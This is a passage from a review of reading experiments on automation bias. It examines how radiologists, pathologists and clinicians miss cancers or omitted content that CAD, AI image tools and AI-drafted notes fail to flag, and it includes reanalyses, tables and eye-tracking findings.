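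Signal detection theory, the statistical model behind the ROC curve, gives a rough idea of how much this could explain. It assumes that each reader recalls a woman when their suspicion exceeds a threshold. Among healthy women whose images had no prompts, readers recalled 12% without CAD and 6% with it. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for healthy and diseased cases, raising the threshold of the readers without CAD enough to match that 6% would have lowered their detection of the unmarked cancers from 46% to about 32%.

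The readers with CAD detected only 21%. A stricter threshold, whether it came from the tool or from the readers' own habits, would therefore account for about 14 of the 25 points lost, leaving 11 unexplained. Excluding the four probably occult cancers reduces the unexplained part to about six points. For the incorrectly marked cancers, the same calculation gives a predicted rate of 55%, close to the observed 53%. These estimates are rough because there were so few cases, but they suggest that greater strictness explains much of the loss, though perhaps not all of it on unmarked images.

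### Stopping early or dismissing a finding

Alberdi and colleagues think that a failed search and a stricter threshold may both have contributed to the loss. Readers may have stopped searching unmarked images too early, or taken a missing prompt as reassurance about an ambiguous finding. Any who took it as reassurance were using CAD to help judge what they saw, although its makers designed it only to show where to look.

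Data from the earlier trial lend some support to the idea of a stricter threshold. Alberdi and colleagues found that when a reader had been unsure about a healthy case without CAD, the same reader's decision with CAD tended to move closer to "no recall". They found no such systematic change for cases with cancer. They think readers took missing prompts as reassurance, but they cannot rule out random variation. Readers' recall decisions on the same case differed between the two sessions about 28% of the time.

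A stricter threshold cannot explain all of the loss on unmarked images. The remainder suggests that the readers' search failed, but the experiment did not record where they looked, and a difference in skill between the two groups could produce the same pattern.

Questionnaires, which only ten of the 20 readers with CAD completed, suggest that some readers did not realize how badly the tool was performing. Four of the ten thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial, when it had missed about twice that proportion. Eight thought the cases were as easy as before or easier. Five found the prompts more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting. They had noticed a real change, since many more images had no prompts, but took it as a sign that the tool was working well.

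Their confidence was reasonable given what they had seen before. Each set in the trial had only one or two unmarked cancers and six to eleven unmarked healthy cases. The new set had nine unmarked cancers and 18 unmarked healthy cases. A reader who had learned from the trial that an image without prompts was usually healthy would have been wrong far more often in the new set, with no warning of the change.

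Alberdi and colleagues accept that it can be rational to rely on the absence of a prompt. They cite research on warning systems suggesting that not acting when no warning appears can be cost-effective. The policy is still unsafe for a woman whose cancer gets no prompt.

Readers using newer tools have better grounds to be reassured by an unmarked image than the readers in 2004 had. In the trial, healthy women were about three times as likely as women with cancer to have images without prompts. In Taib and colleagues' test of a recent product at the developer's threshold, healthy breasts were nearly eight times as likely as breasts with cancer to go unflagged.

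### Stronger and weaker readers

In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalyzed the original trial to look for gains and losses that had cancelled out in the average. The trial's fully crossed design suited this purpose, and the researchers had randomized the order of the sessions.

They gave each of the 60 cancers a difficulty score, d, the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They also gave each reader a score for discriminating ability, s:

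s = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalls women at random scores 0, and one who makes no mistakes scores 1. The 50 readers ranged from 0.37 to 0.76. Povyakalo and colleagues then used logistic regression, a method for modelling the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to estimate how likely a reader of a given ability was to recall a woman whose cancer had a given difficulty. They did this separately for readings with and without CAD and took the difference:

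impact of CAD(d, s) = probability of recall with CAD(d, s) − probability of recall without CAD(d, s)

A map of the results showed gains in one region and losses in another. To check this pattern against the raw data, the researchers divided the readers at an ability of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5. With CAD, the 44 weaker readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), while the six stronger readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder ones (3.4 to 25.7).

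The small gain, spread over nearly 2,000 readings, amounted to about 32 extra correct recalls, while the large loss affected only 89 readings and amounted to about 13 fewer. Without CAD, the stronger readers had recalled 40% of the harder cancers, compared with 29% for the others. A fall of 14.5 points would take them to about 26%, which would eliminate their advantage on these cancers.

This effect is worth investigating but is not yet established. Povyakalo and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, and they chose the dividing lines after seeing where the gains and losses lay. A different boundary would have changed the membership of the group of six and might have shown a smaller loss.

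Regression towards the mean is another possible explanation. Some readers scored well without CAD partly through luck and would tend to score lower the next time, with or without the tool, while unlucky readers would tend to improve. This would make CAD appear to harm the best readers and help the rest, which matches the results. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that it had much effect, because readers' ability scores were not significantly correlated with their sensitivity. But the correlation was close to significant (p = 0.08), so the argument is not decisive. Using a separate set of cases to identify the strongest readers would have avoided the problem.

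The evidence linking the loss to omissions is also mixed. CAD had correctly prompted only four of the 15 harder cancers, so missing prompts could explain the loss. But when Povyakalo and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the cancers that CAD had failed to prompt correctly, they found no significant effect. The model's largest estimated loss was on correctly prompted cancers, which a missing prompt cannot explain. For a reader as able as the best of the 50, the estimated chance of recalling one moderately difficult kind of correctly prompted cancer was 71% without CAD and 28% with it, though this estimate is very uncertain.

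The reanalysis does establish that the trial's null result was weak evidence of safety. An average over all readers and all cancers could have hidden a serious loss in a small group of readings, and those readings would have included many of the cancers that most needed a skilled reader.

### Wrong advice from a supposed AI

The 2004 experiment and the trial used film mammograms and software from before deep learning. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a modern AI system. The researchers simulated the system, so they could decide when it would be wrong.

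The supposed AI suggested a BI-RADS category for each mammogram instead of marking a suspicious place. BI-RADS is the standard scale for assessing mammograms and runs from no abnormality to findings that strongly suggest cancer. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned their own categories to 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

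Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the size and average mammography experience of each group:

| Group | Radiologists | Average mammography experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
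| Very experienced | 5 | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, radiologists with a few months' experience appeared to do almost as well as those with a decade's. Experience made more difference when the suggestions were wrong, but even then the very experienced radiologists chose the wrong category more than half the time. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch calls it surprising that the system's errors affected even highly experienced radiologists.

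The fall from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists does not measure how much wrong advice reduced their accuracy. Dratsch and colleagues had no one read the mammograms without the supposed AI, so the two percentages come from different cases, and the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated only half of those 12 correctly on their own, for example, wrong advice would have reduced their accuracy by 30 points instead of 60.

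These percentages are also not catch rates for omissions, because they combine all 12 wrong suggestions, and only those that pointed towards normal resemble omissions. Dratsch and colleagues' main result on the direction of errors concerns suggestions that were too high, and following one of those is closer to a commission error. On their measure of bias towards these suggestions, inexperienced radiologists averaged 4.0, moderately experienced ones 2.4 and very experienced ones 1.2.

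A category that is too low gives the reader an explicit verdict to adopt, whereas a missing prompt leaves the reader to infer one. The low category also may not change the woman's care. If the tool rates a mammogram as suspicious instead of highly suspicious, and the reader agrees, the woman would normally still have a biopsy. But if the tool rates a suspicious mammogram as benign, and the reader agrees, a cancer could go undiagnosed.

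### What experience protects against

Dratsch and colleagues found that the least experienced radiologists were the most vulnerable, whereas Povyakalo and colleagues found the clearest harm among the best readers. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Povyakalo and colleagues ranked readers by how well they separated cancers from healthy cases in the test rather than by experience, and readers with many years of experience are not always the best at this.

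An AI tool can also lower a skilled reader's catch rate by more points than an inexperienced reader's, even if the skilled reader is less influenced by it. Suppose an inexperienced reader would find 30% of the tool's omissions unaided but abandons half of those findings because the tool has not marked them. The catch rate falls by 15 points, to 15%. If an expert would find 60% unaided and abandons only a third of those findings, the rate falls by 20 points, to 40%, which is still higher than the inexperienced reader's.

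Confidence may partly explain why inexperienced radiologists resisted the AI less. According to Diagnostic Imaging, they gave the supposed AI a median score of nine out of ten for accuracy and gave their own skill two out of ten. Given those scores, it made sense for them to follow the AI. A radiologist with ten years' experience has more reason to trust their own judgement when it differs from the AI's.

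Other, more limited evidence also suggests that experienced readers are less swayed by wrong AI advice. In an experiment covered by AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, automation bias affected 41.7% of the least experienced readers' decisions when the AI's advice was wrong, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced, but each group had only two readers. Neither this experiment nor Dratsch and colleagues' measures the effect of missing prompts separately, so how well experience protects readers against the AI's omissions remains uncertain.

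### More recent experiments and the limits of test sets

Few recent experiments have compared how well readers with and without AI detect the cancers that a modern AI tool misses. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) appraised nine primary studies of AI and clinical reasoning, only one of which tested readers on cancers that the tool had failed to flag. In that eye-tracking experiment, ten British readers had a median sensitivity of 71% on those cancers without AI and 39% with it. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs confirmation, because the group was small and the test set contained unusually many errors.

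Its result nevertheless agrees with those of Ciatto and colleagues' Italian experiment and the 2004 experiment. In all three, readers using the tool detected two-fifths to three-fifths fewer of the cancers it had left unmarked than readers without it. Because the experiments used different products, readers and ways of counting, and each had its own weaknesses, their agreement is better evidence than any one of them that readers can miss a cancer because the tool didn't mark it.

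Readers do not always defer to a tool, however. In Sossavi and colleagues' experiment, when the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision if that opinion came from the AI rather than a person. This result covers all wrong opinions, including false alarms. Because it compares AI with human first opinions, readers could still do worse with an AI opinion than with no first opinion at all.

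The size of the loss in ordinary screening is much less certain, because test sets contain so many omissions. In the 2004 experiment, CAD had missed a cancer in one of every three cases. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports 14 omissions among the 60 cases of the eye-tracking experiment. In ordinary screening, the highest pooled rate for Transpara in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* was about one omission in 830 examinations.

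Frequent omissions could make the loss look smaller than it would be in practice. Readers who see a tool miss several cancers in one session may start to distrust it and search more carefully. In a clinic, they might read hundreds of examinations in which an unmarked image really was healthy before they came across a cancer the tool had missed. The 2004 questionnaires show that readers do not necessarily notice the misses, so they may not become much more careful even in a test set with very frequent omissions.

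A high proportion of cancers can also change the result. Readers who expect cancer in half the cases may search harder and recall more women, with or without a tool. According to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a reading list with extra cancers may subconsciously shift a radiologist's threshold. Alberdi and colleagues also cite a comparison in which readers' accuracy in tests correlated only weakly with their accuracy in clinical work. Their two groups saw the same cases, so the high number of cancers is unlikely to have caused the difference between the groups, but it may have changed the size of that difference.

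In an experiment, unlike in clinical practice, a reader who misses a cancer harms nobody, and one who recalls a healthy woman does not send her for a biopsy. Some readers may therefore work less carefully, while others may search harder than usual because they know that researchers will check their answers. An experiment that lasts one or two sessions also cannot show whether readers come to rely more on the tool over months of daily use, or rely on it less after learning of a cancer it failed to mark.

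## Reading experiments with other images and with AI-written text

In the mammography experiments, readers working without a tool found between a quarter and about 70% of the cancers that the tool missed. Many of those cancers were hard to see, which limits how far a tool's failure to flag them could lower readers' detection rate. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested the opposite case, in which the supposed tool misses lung cancers that radiologists almost always find.

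### Four planted omissions in chest radiographs

Six radiologists interpreted the same 90 chest radiographs on four occasions, at least a month apart. Half of the images showed lung cancer. The radiologists said whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of the image, and an experimenter read it aloud over a video call.

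One of the researchers, not an AI program, chose all of these verdicts in advance, making 78 correct, eight false alarms and four omissions. The radiologists believed that each session tested a different program with an area under the ROC curve above 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The invented verdicts did score above 0.85.

In one of the three AI sessions, the experimenter said that the AI results would be deleted, and in the other two that they would stay in the patient's file. In one of those two, a box also marked the suspicious area whenever the AI's verdict was "Abnormal". One radiologist did not fully believe the cover story, so the analysis covers the other five.

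| Session | Share of the four cancers missed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 0.4 to 16.0% |
| AI result kept on file, no box | 33.0% | 21.5 to 46.9% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 17.7 to 38.1% |
| AI result kept on file, with boxes | 20.7% | 9.4 to 39.6% |

The catch rate therefore fell from about 97% without AI to between 67% and 79% with it. All three increases in misses were statistically significant, but they are based on very few readings. Five radiologists each read four cancers per session, which makes 20 readings, so each reading accounts for five percentage points. The percentages come from a statistical model and don't convert exactly into counts, but they correspond to about one miss at most without AI and roughly four to seven with it. If all five radiologists had missed the same cancer with AI after catching it without, that image alone would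 have added 25 points to the miss rate.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The same radiologists read the same images with and without AI, so a difference between groups cannot explain the loss, although it might in the 2004 mammography experiment. The session without AI always came first, so any memory of the images should have helped the radiologists in the later sessions.

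General reluctance to order scans cannot explain the result either, because the radiologists ordered more scans when the supposed AI called healthy images abnormal. On the eight such images, they asked for a CT scan 51.4% of the time without AI and 80.5% to 86.0% of the time with it. Their decisions moved towards the AI's verdict whether it was normal or abnormal.

A loss of 30 percentage points on these four cancers lowers sensitivity across all 45 by only 2.7 points. The radiologists also detected more cancers when the AI was right, so the loss could easily have gone unnoticed in an overall figure.

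Two features of the experiment probably made the loss larger than it would be with a real tool. The four planted omissions were easier to see than most real ones, and the supposed AI labeled the whole image normal, both in writing and aloud. A tool that only places marks leaves the reader to decide whether the image is normal.

### The record and the box

Bernstein and colleagues tested whether the way a hospital presents AI results changes how readers respond to errors. They expected radiologists to disagree with the AI less often if a record of the disagreement would be kept. For omissions, the difference between 33.0% and 26.7% was in the expected direction but not statistically significant. For false alarms, the difference between 86.0% and 80.5% was smaller but statistically significant. The effect could be stronger in a clinic, because radiologists in an experiment don't risk a lawsuit,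 but that can't be determined from these data.

The boxes seemed to help more. Misses fell from 33.0% to 20.7% (p = 0.04), which is surprising because the images of the four cancers the AI missed had no boxes and were labeled "Normal" in both sessions. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved the radiologists effort on the other images, leaving them more attention for those labeled "Normal".

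The design cannot rule out that the radiologists improved simply because they had seen the images before. The session with boxes always came last, because the boxes would have shown where the cancers were, so the radiologists were seeing each image for the fourth time. The improvement was also only two or three readings out of 20, which is a weak basis for choosing how to display a tool's output.

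### Real omissions on chest radiographs

Ueda, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) used a commercial tool and its real errors in *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers*. Nine general physicians and nine radiologists read 312 radiographs, 59 of them with lung cancer. They drew a box around anything suspicious, then looked at the tool's boxes and could revise their answer. A reader's box counted as correct only if the area it shared with the box marking the true location was at least 30% of the area the two boxes covered together.

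The tool found 39 of the cancers and missed 20. The paper's counts of changed decisions make it possible to separate the two groups:

| | Cancers the tool flagged (39) | Cancers the tool missed (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by the 18 readers | 702 | 360 |
| Found before seeing the tool's output | 485 (69%) | 37 (10%) |
| Found after seeing it | 602 (86%) | 36 (10%) |

The tool did almost no harm. Readers caught 10% of the findings it missed, the same share they caught when reading unaided, and they abandoned one correct finding out of 37.

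Two radiologists who had the patients' CT scans for comparison could see each of these cancers on the radiograph. They marked each one and excluded seven others that they could not see. Knowing where to look evidently made a great difference. Some of the 90% may also be near misses, where a reader noticed the nodule but drew a box that did not overlap enough.

Readers at first drew a box in 163 readings of healthy radiographs that the tool left unmarked. After seeing that the tool had marked nothing, they withdrew 53 of these false findings, or about a third. The missing marks therefore led readers to give up many of their false findings but hardly any of their true ones, which is how they would ideally use the information.

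That result may not hold for harder decisions. Most of the 37 detections by 18 readers could have come from two or three cancers that were fairly obvious to a person, and readers would have had little reason to doubt those.

The contrast with Bernstein and colleagues' experiment is still large, probably because of the order of events. Ueda and colleagues' readers had committed to an answer by drawing a box before the tool showed them anything, while Bernstein and colleagues' radiologists saw the verdict before they answered. But the sequential design would not show whether readers searched less carefully the first time.

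### Experiments that cannot isolate omissions

Many published reading experiments include only totals. In Yoon, Kang and colleagues (2026), *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, six radiologists looked for liver lesions on CT scans of 277 patients with bowel cancer. The tool left 460 of the 989 lesions unmarked, more than half of them smaller than 5 millimetres. Radiologists without AI detected 40% of lesions that small, while the tool detected 17%, so readers who relied on its marks could miss lesions they would have found on their own.

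When asked to report every lesion, the six radiologists made 3,625 correct detections without AI and 3,626 with it. With AI, the three senior radiologists made 73 more correct detections and the three junior ones made 72 fewer. The juniors' drop is consistent with their no longer reporting small lesions that the tool had not marked, but the published totals combine marked and unmarked lesions, so it might have another cause. The drop mattered little clinically in this experiment, because most of the lesions were harmless cysts and detection of metastases barely changed.

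The paper reports a more serious omission, in which the software found nothing in a patient with a 20-millimetre metastasis. In such cases, it displayed a single image with a message that it had identified no liver lesions, which is closer to Bernstein and colleagues' "Normal" than to a missing mark.

Other experiments combine omissions and false alarms into one figure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), for example, found that clinicians' accuracy on cases where the AI was wrong fell from 63% when they worked alone to 53% when they had its advice. The fall is evidence of automation bias, but readers cannot tell how much of it came from missed disease.

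In some experiments, the AI misses nothing. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in arteries that can burst. Ten scans had at least one false alarm from the AI, and the other ten had only correct marks. The false alarms misled the least experienced readers, who rated 63% of the falsely marked places as certainly normal without AI but only 23% with it. For the most experienced readers, the figure was 63% both with and without AI.

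With AI, average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds, and sensitivity rose from 88% to 97%. The tool had marked every aneurysm in the set, so readers could search more quickly and still find them all by checking the marks. The same speed could be dangerous on a scan where the tool had missed one. Many of the readers trusted that the manufacturer had designed the tool for high sensitivity and showed little concern about aneurysms it might miss, although some also said it encouraged complacency. Kim and colleagues' experiment could not test whether that trust was justified.

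### Wrong advice in pathology

Pathologists examine tissue under a microscope or on a scanned slide. Two experiments published in 2026 measured how often AI led them to abandon a correct judgement, which researchers call a negative consultation.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image. Each expert assessed 20 images without AI, then assessed them again two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. They had limited time for half of the images in each round.

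The AI improved the estimates overall, but wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement at a rate of about 7%, within the 6% to 11% range that an earlier review found in other branches of medicine. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it moved the resulting estimates further from the truth.

To see how far the experts moved, researchers can use a standard measure called the weight of advice:

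weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI estimate − first estimate)

An expert who first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 70% and settles on 55% has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate. Its influence grew when time was short. Experts with more experience or more confidence in their unaided work relied less on the AI's estimate.

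Reversals did not rise under time pressure, but there may have been too few of them to reveal a moderate increase. The 28 experts made 560 estimates with AI, half of them under time pressure. If the 7% applies to all of these, there were only about 39 reversals across the two conditions.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger crossover trial. Eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. Their accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it.

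The AI gave a wrong answer in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings. In 32 of those 120 (27%), a pathologist who had been right without AI was wrong with it. But the pathologist adopted the AI's own mistake in only 12 of those 32 readings (10% of the 120). Pathologists do not always give the same answer twice, so some of the other 20 answers may have changed for reasons unrelated to the AI. A count of reversals can therefore overstate automation bias unless researchers also check whether the new answer matched the AI's.

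Neither experiment isolates missed disease. The AI in Rosbach and colleagues' task estimated a percentage for every image, so pathologists never worked with a tool that flagged nothing. Three of the four tasks in Guo and colleagues' trial involved identifying the type of cancer or where it had started. Only the fourth, telling benign from malignant tissue during surgery, included the error of calling a cancer benign.

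### Omissions in AI-written text

When an image tool misses a tumour, the tumour is still on the image in front of the reader, but a drafted note that leaves out a symptom may look complete. As Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, "an omission leaves no text to point at". The reader can notice the gap only by going back to the source or remembering what it contained.

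Omission is also a common error. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of notes that AI drafted from recorded consultations, in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of errors. Three experiments give some idea of how often clinicians notice omissions.

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and planted errors in some of them. The physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. epocrates reports that between 13 and 15 participants failed to deal adequately with the errors, which implies a group of about 20. Fox and colleagues put the catch rate for omissions at about a quarter to a third.

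The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. That counts against the idea that people always find missing content harder to notice than wrong content, although the experiment had few errors of either kind. By contrast, when Fox and colleagues asked language models that check notes automatically to score a flawed note against a complete one, most designs performed close to chance on omissions and much better on false or altered statements.

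In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians reviewed AI summaries of consultations and hospital stays. They had the original text and were told to highlight any important content missing from the summary. In the 38 reviews without further help, they found 50.4% of the omissions and spent an average of 11.4 minutes per review, longer than most clinicians could spend checking a draft in ordinary work.

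In another 37 reviews, a second program flagged sentences that the summary had probably left out. Its flags covered only 56.7% of the missing content. The clinicians found a further 22.3%, roughly half of what the program had not flagged. They found a similar share without flags, so there is no sign that they neglected the unflagged text. But nobody reviewed exactly those omissions without the program. If they were harder to find than average, the similar share could mean that the clinicians searched more carefully when they had the flags.

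The third experiment used radiology reports written by people. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 12 radiologists proofread 100 reports from Chinese emergency departments, half of which contained planted errors. In one type of omission, the conclusion left out an abnormality described in the findings section. One example describes thickened, partly fluid-filled sinuses but concludes "Normal study".

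Fox and colleagues report that radiologists caught 42% to 92% of the omissions in this experiment. The low end looks too high, because Shen and colleagues themselves report rates of 25% and 50% for residents (radiologists in training). The percentages would fit a set of only about a dozen omissions, in which case catching one more or one fewer would change a reader's score by about eight percentage points.

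| | Biro and colleagues | Bedi and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | AI-drafted replies to patients | AI summaries of consultations and hospital stays | Radiology reports written by people |
| Where the missing content was | Not beside the draft | In the original text, available to the reader | Often in another part of the same report |
| Reader's task | Revise the draft if necessary | Highlight missing content | Find errors |
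| Share of omissions caught | About a quarter to a third | 50.4% | 42% to 92%, with lower figures for some residents |

The experiments cannot establish that radiologists catch errors better than primary care physicians, or that having the source to hand doubles the catch rate, because too much else changes from one experiment to the next. A proofreader who compares two paragraphs on the same page, knowing that errors are likely, has a far easier job than a physician trying to get through a list of messages.

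Even the word "omission" covers different things. In Bedi and colleagues' collection of hospital records, the average AI summary left out about 56 important sentences, nearly half of the roughly 115 in the source. Summaries of their consultation transcripts left out about six each. Failing to notice half of 56 omitted sentences, some of which may repeat one another, is not comparable to missing one of two planted errors, and neither is comparable to overlooking a tumour.

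### What the clinician would have written unaided

None of these catch rates is reported with an unaided rate for comparison. For an AI-drafted note, the unaided rate would be how often clinicians include the same item when they write the note themselves, and they leave a great deal out of their own notes.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes that found six omissions. Six physicians had also written notes by hand for the same cases, and 15 of those 36 notes (42%) included the item that the AI had left out. A physician who restored four in ten of the items missing in the AI drafts would look careless if judged by the catch rate alone, but would have done about as well without the AI.

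According to the audit's interpretation, most of the missing items were not critical to safety. The physicians responded very differently to the one invented statement in the 50 drafts. It described treatment that had not taken place, and five of the six physicians removed it. But one invented statement is not enough for a firm comparison.

Fox and colleagues also checked 98 notes that clinicians had written as model answers in two public collections of consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that mattered, and in one collection more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts. The exact counts should be read with some caution, because language models did the checking and Fox and colleagues sell tools for evaluating AI. Even so, a study that treats a clinician's note as complete will not count anything that both the clinician and the AI left out.

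Radiologists can check a drafted report against the scan, but here too it can be hard to agree on what is missing. For *RadRef* (2026), two board-certified radiologists independently counted the omissions in 200 chest radiograph reports, half of them written by AI. The rank correlation between their counts was only 0.386, where 1 would mean that both ranked the reports in the same order. A biopsy-confirmed cancer is either in the report or not, but radiologists may reasonably differ over whether a report should mention a slightly enlarged heart or an old scar. A low catch rate for such findings may partly reflect disagreement about what to report.

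## Eye-tracking studies of readers whose tool has missed a cancer

In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues suspected that readers overlooked some unmarked cancers and saw but dismissed others, but their only evidence was the readers' written decisions. Eye tracking also records where each reader looked and for how long.

### What an eye tracker records

RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes a typical eye tracker, which sits in front of the screen. Two infrared lights illuminate the reader's eyes, a camera captures the reflections, and software calculates where on the screen the reader is looking.

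Eyes move over an image in jumps, with pauses called fixations between them. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) gives a tenth of a second as an example of a fixation's minimum length. People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, so fixations show roughly which parts of an image a reader has examined closely.

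Dwell time is the total time the reader spends looking at a region, such as a tumour. Time to first fixation is how long the reader takes to first look at it. Coverage is the share of the breast or lung that lies within a set distance of the reader's gaze. Some studies also count fixations per second and measure how long each one lasts.

In an early experiment with chest X-rays, which Brunyé and colleagues review, Kundel and Nodine used such records to sort radiologists' errors with lung nodules into three types:

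| Type of error | What the gaze record shows | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Search | No fixation within 2.8° of the nodule | About 30% |
| Recognition | Fixation near the nodule for less than 0.6 seconds | About 25% |
| Decision | Fixation near the nodule for longer than 0.6 seconds, but no correct report | About 45% |

On a screen 60 centimetres away, 2.8° is about 3 centimetres. Radiologists had therefore looked at or near most of the nodules they missed, and they were reading without a tool that could have distracted or reassured them.

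The boundaries between these types are partly a matter of convention. Other researchers have used a cut-off of one second, and a long look can mean that the reader is still struggling to make out the nodule. A lesion can also count as looked at under one distance rule and overlooked under another. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer*, a review of eye-tracking studies, gives the useful field of view as 5° for chest radiographs and 2.7° for CT scans.

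### Fourteen omissions, read without AI and with it

The eye-tracking experiment in Sánchez's appraisal most directly tests what readers do when a modern tool misses a cancer. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from England's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to interpret 60 mammography cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. The tool, made by Lunit, displayed a prompt on any region that scored at least 10 out of 100.

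The tool had missed 14 of the 40 cases with cancer and raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 healthy ones. In an earlier test at the same threshold, Taib and colleagues found that a commercial tool left 11% of cancerous breasts unflagged, so misses were about three times as common in this set.

Median sensitivity on the 14 cancers the AI missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers to five or six. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance was 0.002. The unaided rate was high compared with the 25% in Ciatto and colleagues' experiment, so most of these cancers were visible to an experienced reader, which left room for a large drop.

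The session without AI always came first, so memory of the images is unlikely to explain the loss. But nobody read the set twice without AI, and readers may have become more reluctant to recall women for some other reason.

The readers also had little experience of using AI, as Hall notes. All 14 omissions came from one product, and another product might miss cancers that are harder to see. Readers would find fewer of those cancers even without AI, so that product's omissions could reduce detection by less.

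### Fewer recalls on healthy cases too

On the 14 healthy cases with false alarms, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie shows one of these cases, a mammogram on which the tool displayed three prompts. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without AI, but only two did with it. The prompts had low scores of 10, 35 and 35 out of 100, which may have reassured readers.

Hall takes the result as a sign that readers handle false alarms well. Readers did improve, but the median reader still recalled about 61% of these healthy women. Taib and colleagues suggest that, because readers may dismiss false alarms, vendors should concentrate on reducing omissions without adding prompts. That is difficult to do by lowering the threshold, since a lower threshold generally produces more prompts, and prompts take time to check. Median reading time was 25 seconds for cases without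 prompts and 34 seconds for those with four or more.

Specificity also rose, and readers recalled fewer women in both groups, so a stricter threshold for recall could explain some of the missed cancers. The bell-curve model applied earlier to the 2004 experiment gives a rough estimate of how many. A shift that cut recalls on the healthy cases from 79% to 61% would also cut detection of the omitted cancers from 71% to about 52%. That accounts for 19 of the 32 percentage points lost and leaves 13 for something else, such as a poorer search.

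This calculation assumes that readers became equally strict about both groups. They may not have, because the healthy cases had prompts and the cancers had none in the right place.

### A small change in gaze

On the cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.47 fixations per second without AI and 0.44 with it. Fixations also shortened slightly in one group of cases, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Taib and colleagues' conference abstract and Hall identify that group as false alarms, whereas AuntMinnie identifies it as omissions.

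Hall quotes Taib and colleagues as attributing the undetected cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* goes further and states that the gaze data "explained the mechanism". The change in gaze is too small to support that claim. The fixation rate fell by about 6%, while detection fell by 45%. Over a 25-second reading, the lower rate amounts to less than one lost fixation. Losing one fixation could matter a great deal if it would have landed on the cancer, but a rate for the whole image cannot show that.

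The missed cancers could also have caused the change in gaze. A reader who spots a suspicious shadow usually looks at it again before marking it. If each detection adds two fixations, 32 fewer detections per 100 readings would lower the average by 0.64 fixations per reading, even if readers searched just as thoroughly as before. That is most of the observed drop of about 0.75.

Taib and colleagues' finding that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong also fits this explanation. A reader looking at an image without prompts can't tell whether the tool missed a cancer or correctly found nothing, so if the lack of prompts made readers search less, they should also have searched less on healthy images without prompts. But there were only six such images, so a change of 6% could easily have gone unnoticed.

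### Less of the breast covered

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues recorded a clearer change in where readers looked. Twelve screening radiologists from ten institutions read 150 mammography examinations, half of them from patients with cancer, both with and without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
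| Area under the ROC curve | 0.93 | 0.97 | < 0.001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
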